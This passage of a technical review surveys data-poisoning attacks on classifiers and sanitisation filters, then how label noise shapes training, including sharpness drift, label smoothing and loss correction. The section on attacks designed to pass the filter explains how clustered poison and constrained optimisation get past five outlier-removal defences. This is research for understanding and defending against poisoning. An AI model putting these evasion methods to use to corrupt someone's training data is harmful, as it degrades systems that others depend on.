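The theory is also weaker for estimated centroids. Each poisoned example affects whether the others pass, so repeating a single example is no longer always the best attack. For two-class support vector machines, Steinhardt and colleagues showed that four distinct examples are enough for the best attack, and they could compute the best positions for a given share of poison at each. They chose these shares by random sampling, which may miss the best combination for the attacker. The guarantee that attack and bound converge also no longer applies.

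All these results concern one type of model. As a NIPS reviewer pointed out, a different classifier might resist the attack on IMDB, and other models might be vulnerable even when a support vector machine trained on the same data is resilient.

### Why flipped labels did little harm

Steinhardt and colleagues also tried a simple attack that copies clean examples, flips their labels and inserts the copies that pass the filter. On images, it did much less damage than their own attack, and it failed on text.

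The filter explains most of this. A typical 1 is close to the average 1, so a copy labelled as a 7 is far from the average 7 and the filter removes it. In the one-feature example, every flipped copy is at a distance of 2 from its new centroid, so even the wider filter removes them all. The copies that pass mostly come from examples that already resemble the other class. These are near the decision boundary, where a wrong label affects the model less. An attacker who can choose inputs can avoid both problems. On MNIST-1-7, the strongest attack placed most of its poison around a single point at the edge of the feasible set, where the loss was high and every example pushed the model in the same direction.

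Inserting a mislabelled copy of a point is also weaker than flipping the point's label, because the correctly labelled original stays in the training set. In the thousand-point example, the attack that needed 251 flips would need 501 inserted copies.

For the same reason, the 2017 bound does not cover an attacker who changes existing labels. Its second step requires every clean example to remain in the training data with its correct label. Flipping a label removes a correctly labelled example and adds a mislabelled one, so the total that the bound limits no longer includes the loss on the removed example.

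### Attacks designed to pass the filter

The same three researchers then tried to break outlier removal more generally. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, first released in 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) tested five filters that learn what is normal from the poisoned data. Existing attacks, which were not designed to avoid detection, failed against them. The new attacks got past all five by combining two ideas. The researchers placed poisoned examples in a tight cluster, which looks normal to filters that are sensitive to a few examples. For the other filters, they treated the detection threshold as a constraint and searched for the most harmful examples within it.

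| Filter | What it removes | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Examples far from the centroid of their class | The attacker stays within the allowed distance |
| Slab | Examples far from the centroid along the line between classes | The attacker stays within the allowed distance |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model has more reason to fit a cluster than a single example |
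| Singular-value decomposition | Examples outside the main directions in which the data vary | A cluster can become part of a main direction |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The cluster's members are one another's neighbours |

In the simplest cases, clustering the poisoned examples does not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression with a fixed filter and convex feasible sets, two distinct poisoned examples, one for each class, can achieve whatever a more varied attack could. The attacker repeats them as often as the budget allows. With 3% poison, an attacker on the Enron dataset can place 124 examples, and six identical ones are enough to defeat the nearest-neighbour filter.

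The remaining difficulty is the nested optimisation, and Koh and colleagues developed three ways around it:

- The influence attack estimates how moving each poisoned example would change the test loss and moves it in the most harmful direction. This is slow on large data sets and can get stuck.
- The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts by choosing "decoy" parameters that give a high test error but a low training error. It then looks for poison that would make the defender's training end at those parameters.
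- The min-max attack adapts the 2017 algorithm. The original looks for examples with a high loss, which a loss filter can detect, so the new version also requires the poison to have a low loss under the decoy parameters.

The attacker added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set, and each filter removed 5% of the examples in each class. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The attacker in the main experiments knew the test examples in advance, but Koh and colleagues found that strong attacks were possible without this knowledge.

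They also found that stronger regularisation can make a model more vulnerable. A penalty on large weights limits the influence of any one example, but it also makes the model less able to fit the small amount of poison. With a hinge loss, an example affects the decision boundary until the model fits it with a sufficient margin, so poison that the model can't fit continues to affect the boundary. A regulariser can therefore increase the damage from coordinated errors even though it reduces overfitting to accidental ones.

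The new attacks are consistent with the 2017 bounds. Koh and colleagues reported their large increases on text, where the earlier bounds had never ruled out serious damage. Their filters also removed only 5% of each class, whereas the ideal filter had excluded about 30%, and estimated what was normal from poisoned data. The low bounds for MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish still hold under their original assumptions, which include a filter that no poison can influence. A defender with a trusted sample of clean data might come close to having such a filter, but one who learns the filter from the collected data would not. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) likewise concludes that attackers can easily break filters learned from the collected data by placing poisoned examples near one another.

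### Average loss and single predictions

Even an exact version of the 2017 bound would limit only the average loss. An error rate of at most 10% still allows up to 100 mistakes among 1,000 test images, and the attacker may be able to influence which images those are. This limitation matters little if the attacker wants to make a spam filter useless in general, but an attacker who wants one fraudulent payment to pass needs only a single error, which hardly changes the average.

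A guarantee for one prediction instead specifies how much poison the training data can contain before the model's answer to that input could change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) is an early example. Neither guarantee implies the other, because poison can still change individual predictions when the average loss is low, and a guarantee that one prediction will stay the same doesn't cover other predictions or show that this one is correct. The 2017 method also depends on a convex loss and a particular kind of filter, while *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify standard training without changing it.

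## Which solution label noise leads training to, 2020 to 2026

Random label flips affect training under cross-entropy because they soften the labels on average. Under squared loss, networks trained with fresh zero-mean noise in the targets reach different solutions from networks trained without it, which is more puzzling because the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged.

Label noise can affect which solution training reaches because a model with more parameters than it needs has many solutions with zero training loss, often joined in a continuous curve or surface. Ordinary training stops at the first one it reaches. Fresh label noise keeps the parameters moving, and the random steps add up to a slow drift along the set of solutions, usually towards lower sharpness. Sharpness here is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvature along every parameter axis.

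### Fitting uv = 1

The smallest example has two parameters, u and v, whose product should equal 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)², so (4, 0.25), (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent that starts at (4, 0.25) never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

Now add fresh noise. At each step the target is 1 + ε, where ε is +σ or −σ with equal probability. Let r = uv − 1 − ε be the noisy residual and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The updates are

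u ← u − ηrv and v ← v − ηru.

Square both and subtract. The terms containing 2ηruv cancel, which leaves

u² − v² ← (u² − v²)(1 − η²r²).

This holds exactly at every step. The residual r is positive about as often as negative, so its direct effects cancel over time, but r² is never negative, so its effect accumulates. The gap between u² and v² shrinks whatever the sign of the noise.

On the curve uv = 1, the sharpness is u² + v². Its minimum is 2, where u and v are equal, and it is about 16 at (4, 0.25). With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, r² averages about 1.09 at the start and 1.01 near the end, so each step reduces the gap by about 0.01%. These averages are slightly above σ² because uv fluctuates around 1. The table gives the point on the curve around which the parameters fluctuate.

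| Steps | u² − v² | u | v | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 2.39 | 0.42 | 5.9 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| 50,000 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2.0 |

The drift is slow because its rate is proportional to η². Multiplying the learning rate by ten makes the drift a hundred times faster, while averaging the noise over a batch of 256 makes it 256 times slower. Fixed noise does not cause this drift here. If the target is always 1 + ε, training reaches uv = 1 + ε, the residual falls to zero and the parameters stop changing.

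Every solution on the curve computes the same product, so the drift in this example changes the sharpness eightfold without changing any predictions. The example doesn't show whether the drift improves predictions in larger models.

### Why the drift favours low sharpness

In a general model with output f, adding noise ε to one example's label changes the parameter update by ηε∇f, where η is the learning rate and ∇f is the gradient of f on that example. At a solution with zero loss, the Hessian of the squared loss is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples. The gradient noise caused by the noisy labels therefore has a covariance of σ² times the Hessian, where σ² is the variance of ε. This noise is strong in directions where the loss curves steeply and absent in directions that leave every training output unchanged.

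Take one direction with curvature h, and let z be the distance from the solution along it. Each step pulls z back and adds noise:

z ← (1 − ηh)z + ησ√h ξ,

where ξ is random with mean zero and variance 1. A larger h strengthens both the noise and the pull, and for small η the two effects cancel, so the variance of z settles at ησ²/2 whatever the curvature. The average loss in this direction is then ½h × ησ²/2. Added up over all directions, it is

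(ησ²/4) × trace of the Hessian.

The solutions are like the floor of a valley. Label noise keeps the parameters above the floor, and higher where the walls are steeper. Their average height therefore falls along the valley towards flatter solutions, and training moves in that direction. In the two-parameter example, the average height is about 0.04 at (4, 0.25) and 0.005 at (1, 1).

The exact calculation confirms the factor of a quarter. The penalty (ησ²/4)(u² + v²) has gradient (ησ²/2)(u, v), so one gradient descent step of size η on this penalty multiplies u² − v² by about 1 − η²σ², as the noise does.

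By the same argument, there is no drift if f is linear in its parameters, because its gradient and the sharpness are then the same at every solution. Zero-mean noise on the targets of a linear regression therefore does not favour one solution over another.

Even without label noise, SGD is noisy because each batch contains different examples. Wu, Wang and Su, in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, found that this noise also concentrates in steep directions, but its size is proportional to the loss, so it disappears at a perfect fit. They proved that, when the noise aligns with the curvature in this way, SGD can remain only at solutions whose sharpness is at most a constant times √B/η, where B is the batch size. They measure sharpness by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ordinary SGD therefore escapes solutions that are too sharp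 for its learning rate but can stay at any solution below that limit, where label noise would continue to act.

### From a local nudge to a destination

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* gave the first general result. This 2019 paper covers networks of any width, depth and connectivity, provided the output is smooth in the parameters. It proves that a zero-error solution attracts label-noise SGD if and only if it is a local minimum, among zero-error solutions, of

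(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖².

This average squared gradient equals the trace of the Hessian at such solutions when the loss has a factor of ½. The paper also notes that SGD with fresh label noise of +σ or −σ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set that contains every example twice, labelled once y + σ and once y − σ. No model can fit both copies, so the residuals never vanish. Fixed wrong labels can therefore cause the same drift if they contradict each other.

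In one experiment, a model was trained to reconstruct a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. A matrix's rank is the number of independent rows it has, so a low-rank matrix has a simple structure. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise, but test error stayed high without the noise and fell to zero with it. In another experiment, a two-layer network was fitted to 12 points in the plane. Ordinary SGD produced curves with unnecessary bends that differed from run to run, while training with label noise produced nearly straight lines between neighbouring points.

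The theorem describes only a small neighbourhood of one solution. It covers parameter movement over a distance of about η^0.4, which is too short to change a model's predictions noticeably. Two years of further work extended it to the parameters' whole path.

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies label noise in a model whose output is Σ vⱼ²xⱼ, where only a few of the d features matter. An example with three features shows how the drift caused by label noise can improve predictions. The training inputs are (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), both with the label 1. Any solution with v₁² = 1 and v₂² = v₃² fits them. Suppose that only the first feature matters, so the correct prediction for a new input (1, 1, 1) is 1.

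Full-batch gradient descent from v = (2, 2, 2) reduces v₁ to 1 but leaves v₂ and v₃ at 2, because the two examples push them equally in opposite directions. The resulting prediction for (1, 1, 1) is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. With label noise and the loss ½(f − y)², a step on either example multiplies one of v₂ and v₃ by 1 − 2ηr and the other by 1 + 2ηr, where r = f − y. Each step therefore multiplies their product by 1 − 4η²r². With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the product falls from 4 to 0.04 in about 11,000 steps, and the prediction falls to about 1.1, apart from fluctuations caused by the noise. The sharpness, 4(v₁² + v₂² + v₃²), falls from 36 to just over 4.

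HaoChen and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD recovers the few relevant features from a starting point of any size. The number of examples required grows roughly as the square of the number of relevant features. The proof assumes very strong noise and a learning rate that falls in three stages. Statisticians can already solve this problem with fewer examples by penalising the sum of the weights, so the theorem explains how noise acts but does not provide a better method.

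They also showed that the noise must scale with the parameters. If a number starts at 1 and is multiplied at random by 1.1 or 0.9 at each step, its mean stays at 1, but only because a few runs grow very large. One step up and one step down multiply it by 0.99, so a typical value after 1,000 steps is 0.007. If each step instead adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the number wanders without settling near zero. HaoChen and colleagues proved a version of this contrast for their model. With at most a third as many examples as features, continuous-time gradient descent with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction has no stable long-run distribution, even when the correct weights are all zero.

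Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the theory to general smooth models with a constant learning rate. They proved that label-noise SGD, started close to a zero-loss solution, comes near a stationary point of

L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ησ²/B.

Here L is the clean training loss and R is a measure of sharpness. A stationary point is one where the slope is zero, so it need not be the flattest solution. In terms of the Hessian's eigenvalues hᵢ, which are the curvatures along its main directions,

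R = Σ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + η²hᵢ³/48 + …).

For small learning rates only the first term matters, and R tends to a quarter of the trace. At larger rates the later terms penalise the steepest directions more heavily. These terms explain the extra 9% in r² at the start of the two-parameter example.

Their theorem also covers classification with randomly flipped labels. Under the logistic loss with a flip rate p and a small η, the penalty is ηp(1 − p)/(4B) times the average squared gradient of the model's output. A flip rate of 20% gives a penalty about 1.8 times as strong as a rate of 10%. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, strengthens the penalty tenfold at its usual setting of 0.9.

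Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path along the zero-loss solutions. They let the learning rate η tend to zero and sped up time by a factor of 1/η², so that the slow drift remains visible while the fast fluctuations average out. With label noise, the parameters then follow a smooth, deterministic path along these solutions, in the direction that reduces the trace fastest and at a speed proportional to its slope.

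This allowed Li, Wang and Arora to improve the result on sparse features. With a constant learning rate, label-noise SGD needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, where κ is the number of relevant features among d. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Gradient descent from a very large starting point needs a number proportional to d, because it stops at the solution nearest to where it began. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, gradient descent from such a starting point has an expected test loss of at least 90% of the loss from always predicting zero.

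Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* that, for a class of two-layer networks, label noise with a small enough learning rate leads to the flattest of all zero-loss solutions rather than to a poor local minimum of sharpness. In that solution, all hidden units respond identically to any given training input, so the network uses a single feature, however many units it has. The proof applies to activation functions such as z³ + z, with output weights fixed at 1 and at least as many input dimensions as examples.

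### Weak signals, wide networks and Adam

Huang and colleagues, who proved that fresh flips restrain memorisation, described the effect of label noise in terms of learning speed rather than sharpness, comparing how quickly a network learns the signal and the noise patches. The signal appears in all n examples but each patch in only one, so the network memorises a patch faster than it learns the signal only if the patch's squared length is more than about n times the signal's. When it is, ordinary gradient descent fits the data through the patches, which leaves almost no gradient, and the network stops learning the signal before it has learned enough of it to matter.

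Random flips prevent this by keeping the loss up. They reduce the error on new data from at least 24% to below 2exp(−Cd/n²), where d is the number of dimensions and C is a constant, but training takes longer. The guarantee requires d to be at least about n², ignoring constants and logarithms. In the paper's simulation, n² was 40,000 and d was only 2,000, so the method seems to work somewhat beyond the range of the proof.

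Zhang, Zhou and colleagues studied very wide networks in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026). From the usual random start, such a network can fit its data while each weight hardly moves, so it behaves like a linear model and learns no new features. Theorists call this the lazy regime, as opposed to the rich regime, where the weights change substantially.

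Their analysis generalises the two-parameter example. Take a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. A step on input x with noisy residual r changes ‖w‖² − a² by

η²r²(a²‖x‖² − (w·x)²).

With a single input equal to 1, this is the rule for u² − v². In a wide network, *a* starts small, so the change is usually negative, and the incoming weights shrink and eventually leave the lazy regime. Once all the weights are small, the hidden units turn towards the correct solution, as they would after a small random start. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues analysed this later phase with noise-free gradient descent to keep the mathematics manageable, so their theorems do not cover a single noisy run from start to finish.

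Most large models train with Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of that parameter's gradients. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved that because of this scaling, training with label noise under Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, rather than the sum of the entries themselves, as it does under SGD.

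In HaoChen and colleagues' model, each diagonal entry of the Hessian is proportional to a feature's weight, wⱼ = vⱼ². SGD therefore reduces the sum of the weights, and Adam reduces the sum of their square roots. Splitting a weight of 1 into two halves leaves the SGD penalty at 1 but raises the Adam penalty from 1 to 1.41, so Adam favours solutions with fewer features more strongly than SGD does. In sparse regression experiments, Adam recovered the correct features from less data than SGD. It had no advantage in reconstructing low-rank matrices, probably because a small sum of square roots does not imply a low rank.

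### Measurements in larger networks

None of these theorems covers a standard image classifier trained in the usual way. They assume smooth activations, tiny learning rates, training that starts near zero loss, or a two-layer network. The evidence for larger networks is experimental.

Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise can move a network away from a solution that generalises poorly. They produced two such solutions by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy. Full-batch gradient descent gave a test accuracy of 76%, and memorising random labels before training on the true ones gave 48%. Ordinary SGD would stay at these solutions because almost no gradient remains. When they flipped 20% of labels afresh at each step, the network left both. From the full-batch solution it reached the test accuracy of a normal SGD run, and from the random-label solution it came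 within one percentage point of it. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose.

HaoChen and colleagues trained a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100 with large batches, which make training less random than small batches do and usually lead to worse generalisation. Label noise improved the result by about 15%, matching small-batch training, while Gaussian noise of the best size improved it by only about 2%.

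Huang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on part of CIFAR-10 after adding random high-frequency patterns to the images. Label noise improved test accuracy at every pattern strength, and the improvement was larger with stronger patterns. This is in line with Huang and colleagues' theory of weak signals.

The improvement was smaller in a more ordinary setting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs without momentum or weight decay, a standard regulariser that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Flipping labels at rates of 5%, 10% and 20% raised test accuracy by around 1.5 percentage points in each case. Networks trained with flipped labels also kept more of their accuracy when a given share of their weights was removed. In a separate test on 64 images, a wide network trained without label noise closely followed its linear approximation. When trained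 with label noise, the network departed from that approximation and its first-layer weights shrank.

Label noise thus helped most when training lacked something else, such as the random variation of small batches. The 1.5-point gain is over a baseline without weight decay. Weight decay also shrinks weights, so its effect may overlap with that of label noise. An overlap would fit the earlier comparisons on CIFAR-100, in which DisturbLabel slightly reduced the accuracy of networks with standard settings.

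The classification experiments also have two possible explanations, because flipping labels under cross-entropy both softens the labels on average and adds noise to the gradient. Separating the two effects requires comparing flipped labels with smoothed labels as well as with unmodified ones.

### Flat solutions and good predictions

These gains are usually explained by saying that label noise leads training to flatter solutions, which generalise better. The theorems support the claim that label noise leads to flatter solutions in their settings, but the claim that flatter solutions generalise better is much less well supported.

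The main objection is that sharpness depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself. The points (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) give the same predictions but have sharpnesses of 16 and 2. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that the same applies to networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing those coming out by 10 changes the curvature but leaves every output the same. Such rescaling can therefore make a network arbitrarily sharp without affecting its accuracy.

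This rules out raw sharpness as a measure of how well a network will generalise, but the drift still matters. Label noise moves the parameters towards the flattest representation of a function, and the sharpness there depends on the function. In the two-parameter model, the lowest sharpness for a product w is 2|w|. In HaoChen and colleagues' model, it is proportional to the sum of the weights, so minimising it selects a function with small weights, often with few of them nonzero.

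Whether that function predicts well depends on the task. Suppose all three features in the three-feature example matter equally, so the correct weights are (1, 1, 1) instead of (1, 0, 0). The two training labels are still 1, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the training data are the same in both cases. Label noise again leads to the flattest solution, which ignores the second and third features and predicts 1 for the input (1, 1, 1), but the correct answer is now 3. Theorems on sparse recovery exclude this case by assuming that few features matter.

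Gatmiry and colleagues observe that the connection between flat solutions and simple models is poorly understood, and that earlier proofs concern somewhat contrived settings. Damian and colleagues offer a partial argument for the connection in larger networks. Their penalty limits how strongly the output responds to changes in the parameters, and this sensitivity appears in known bounds on the error on new data. But they derive the connection only informally, ignoring higher-order terms.

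The experiments do not isolate the effect of sharpness either. In the ResNet-18 runs, accuracy and the trace of the Hessian changed together during training, but the size of the weights and the features the network used may have changed too. Similarly, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat solutions, may succeed because it leads to better features rather than because of flatness itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that SAM also shrinks the first-layer weights and moves networks out of the lazy regime.

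### When uneven noise increases sharpness

Label noise can also make the solution sharper rather than flatter. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, showed this by solving a model of linear networks with any number of layers and several outputs, where the noise can be larger on some outputs than on others. They argue that SGD favours the solutions at which its gradients fluctuate least. These are the flattest solutions if the noise is equally strong and independent across all outputs, but otherwise they can be much sharper.

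A network with two outputs and three parameters, u₁, u₂ and v, shows why. For an input of 1, the outputs are u₁v and u₂v, and the targets are 1 and 0. Every solution has u₁v = 1 and u₂ = 0, and its sharpness is u₁² + 2v². The noise has variance σ₁² on the first target and σ₂² on the second.

Noise on the second target moves u₂ by an amount proportional to v, so a smaller v reduces the fluctuations. But u₁ must then grow to keep u₁v at 1. The calculation used for u² − v² shows that, for small learning rates, the two effects balance when

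u₁²/v² = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/σ₁².

| Noise variance on second output, relative to first | u₁² | v² | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 99 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.2 |
| 9,999 | 100 | 0.01 | 100.02 |

Equal noise on the outputs gives the flattest solution, with a sharpness of 2.83. As the noise on the second output grows, the sharpness rises without limit, so training that starts at the flattest solution would move away from it. This does not happen in the earlier results because a model with one output has only one noise level, which makes the covariance of the noise proportional to the Hessian. The two are no longer proportional when a model has several outputs with uneven noise.

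All the solutions in the table compute the same function, so here too a large change in sharpness has no effect on predictions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues' theorem describes the minimum of a modified loss that approximates SGD at small learning rates, not SGD itself. However, in their experiments with non-linear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, more uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions, in both regression and classification.

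## Whether injected noise helps when labels are already wrong, 2020 to 2026

Most experiments on deliberate noise started from correct labels, but large data sets usually contain some wrong ones. Researchers have found that adding more noise can stop a network from memorising these errors, but can also obscure the information in the correct labels. Label smoothing usually helps when a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, and can hurt when more than half are. There is much less evidence about errors that an attacker has chosen.

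### Undoing a known flip rate

For a learner who knows the flip rate, theory recommends the opposite of smoothing. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues described a method, now called loss correction, that cancels the average effect of random flips. Suppose there are two labels and each flips with probability q. The learner gives the loss on the observed label a weight a, and the loss on the other label a weight b. The average over the flips equals the loss on the true label if

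a(1 − q) + bq = 1 and aq + b(1 − q) = 0.

The solution is

a = (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and b = −q/(1 − 2q).

For q = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Smoothing that mimics the same flip rate uses 0.8 and 0.2, so the second label's weight is positive instead of negative. The last column shows the average weight that the true label receives when 20% of labels are wrong.

| Training loss | Weight on observed label | Weight on other label | Average weight on true label |
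|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Smoothed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Corrected | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 |

The correction is exact on average, but a network that memorises single examples escapes the averaging. If m is the margin measured against the observed label, the corrected logistic loss on one example is

(4/3) log(1 + exp(−m)) − (1/3) log(1 + exp(m)).

This loss falls without limit as m grows, so training pushes the network to become ever more confident in each label it can memorise, including the wrong ones. The smoothed loss is lowest at m = ln 4, or about 1.39, and rises beyond that point, which discourages greater confidence.

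The original version is called backward correction. A gentler version, forward correction, applies the flip rate to the model's predictions instead of the loss. If the model is certain of a class, forward correction treats this as an 80% chance of observing that label, so the loss on a wrong label never exceeds −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

### Smoothing with a fifth of the labels wrong

*Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods on image data with 20% symmetric noise, fixed before training. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over five runs. The smoothing share ε was 0.1, and both corrections also used a setting of 0.1.

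| Data and network | Ordinary loss | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

Smoothing raised accuracy by three to four percentage points, while backward correction did worse than no correction. But the setting of 0.1 was too low for a noise rate of 20%. All three methods improved at settings well above the true noise rate, and loss correction generally gave the best accuracies. On ImageNet, smoothing raised accuracy from 70.9% to at most 71.6%, and forward correction raised it to 73.4%.

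Label smoothing reduced memorisation. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32 trained with the ordinary loss reproduced the wrong label for 17.9% of the mislabelled training images and predicted the true class for 39.9%. With smoothing at ε = 0.2, these figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images also rose slightly.

Lukasik and colleagues attribute the improvement to shrinkage. The smoothed loss is proportional to the ordinary loss plus a term that treats all classes alike, whatever the label. In a linear model, that term is lowest when all the weights are zero, so it acts much like a penalty on large weights. In their example with two clusters of points in the plane, flipping 5% of the negative labels moved the boundary of a logistic regression towards the negative cluster, and either smoothing or a weight penalty moved it back.

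Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, though. In a linear model with squared loss and centred data, their formula shows that smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − ε, so all the scores shrink in proportion and the predicted class stays the same. They left open how smoothing and shrinkage are formally related, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) found little theory to explain why smoothing can do better than loss correction.

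Müller and colleagues had found that, in distillation, smoothing the teacher's labels harmed the student when the data were clean. With 20% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, however, the same smoothing raised a ResNet-56 student's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6%.

### Negative smoothing

Randomly flipped labels are already smoothed on average, so a learner who adds more smoothing may overshoot. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, worked out how much to add. With two classes, flips at rate q amount to smoothing with a share of 2q. If r* is the best share on clean data, the best share to add to the noisy data is

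r = (r* − 2q)/(1 − 2q).

With q = 0.2 and r* = 0.6, the learner should still add a share of 0.33. If r* is 0.4, the flips already provide the right amount of smoothing. If r* is zero, the share is −0.67, which undoes the smoothing caused by the errors. The two labels then have weights of 1.33 and −0.33, the same as in loss correction.

Their experiments on CIFAR images tested three positive shares, from 0.4 to 0.8, and six negative ones, from −0.4 to −6. The table gives the best average test accuracy in each range under symmetric noise.

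| Data | Labels wrong | Ordinary loss | Best positive smoothing | Best negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 48.0% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

These results conflict with those of Lukasik and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Both groups found that smoothing helps at 20% noise. At 60%, it gave lower accuracy than the ordinary loss on CIFAR-10 but still helped on CIFAR-100. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) likewise describes the disagreement as a problem of smoothing too much when noise is high. On asymmetric noise, which affects some classes more than others, positive smoothing did better at 20% (90.5% against 89.7%) and negative smoothing did slightly better at 30% (88.3% against 87.9%).

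The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. For ten classes and r* = 0, it gives best shares of about −0.3, −0.8 and −2 at the three CIFAR-10 noise rates, but the best share in the experiments was −6 each time, the most extreme value tested. Like loss correction, the formula assumes averages over the noise. Wei, Liu and colleagues also found that training could get stuck at poor solutions when it used negative smoothing from the start, so they tried both kinds of smoothing from the start and after a period of ordinary training, and reported the better result. A network tends to learn the correctly labelled examples first, so switching later strengthens patterns that are mostly right.

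Some methods designed for noisy labels work better than either kind of smoothing. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with 60% label noise, one such method, ELR, reached 88.9% accuracy, while negative smoothing reached 77.8%.

### Fresh noise on top of fixed errors

Smoothing changes the average loss, so we can learn little from these experiments about the jitter that fresh noise adds. *Noise against noise* (2021) isolated that jitter by adding random numbers with mean zero to the targets at every step. This leaves the average loss unchanged but keeps the parameters moving even after the network has fitted every label, including the wrong ones.

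Injecting noise into the labels reduced the harm from fixed wrong labels and improved generalisation over ordinary training. It also improved methods that select trustworthy examples or correct suspicious labels. Noise applied directly to the parameters did not have the same benefit, which is consistent with HaoChen and colleagues' finding that the noise has to scale with the parameters. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, an independent re-implementation, *re sln*, adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gap between the targets for the labelled class and the others. The tuning procedure chooses this value on 5,000 held-out examples whose labels are also noisy, so it needs no clean data.

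The effect of extra noise also depends on which images carry it. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong and added further images with fixed random labels. Adding images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes lowered test accuracy, but adding enough images of other things raised it above the accuracy reached with no extra images. No CIFAR-10 label is right for these other images, so learning a random one conflicts less with the correct labels. The enlarged training set also takes longer to memorise, which delays memorisation of the original errors. Wei, Tao and colleagues then redrew the extra labels every epoch so that the network could never finish memorising them.

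Fresh label flips are also used in adversarial training, where a network trains on inputs altered slightly to make it fail. Such networks can overfit, and their accuracy on new altered inputs then falls as training continues. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, 2021) flips random labels at each epoch and raises the flip rate once this overfitting begins. The method improved on standard adversarial training. This is not evidence that it protects against poisoned labels, because the attacks it defends against alter inputs, and it works even when every stored label is correct.

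### Augmented copies keep their wrong labels

Data augmentation, another common regulariser, trains a model on altered versions of its inputs, such as mirrored or rotated images. Each version usually keeps the original label, so one mislabelled image produces many mislabelled variants. In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, Zheng and Teng (2026) derived conditions under which augmentation does more harm than good when some labels are wrong. They argue that augmentation changes the distribution the model learns from without adding independent examples, and call it an "uncertainty amplifier" even when all the labels are correct.

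Zheng and Teng support that broader claim by arguing that augmentation loosens their bounds on the error. A looser bound allows a larger error but doesn't show that one occurs, and in practice augmentation often reduces the error. For example, random cropping and mirroring clearly reduced it in Xie and colleagues' experiments on clean CIFAR-10. Zheng and Teng also warn that their proofs may contain minor errors.

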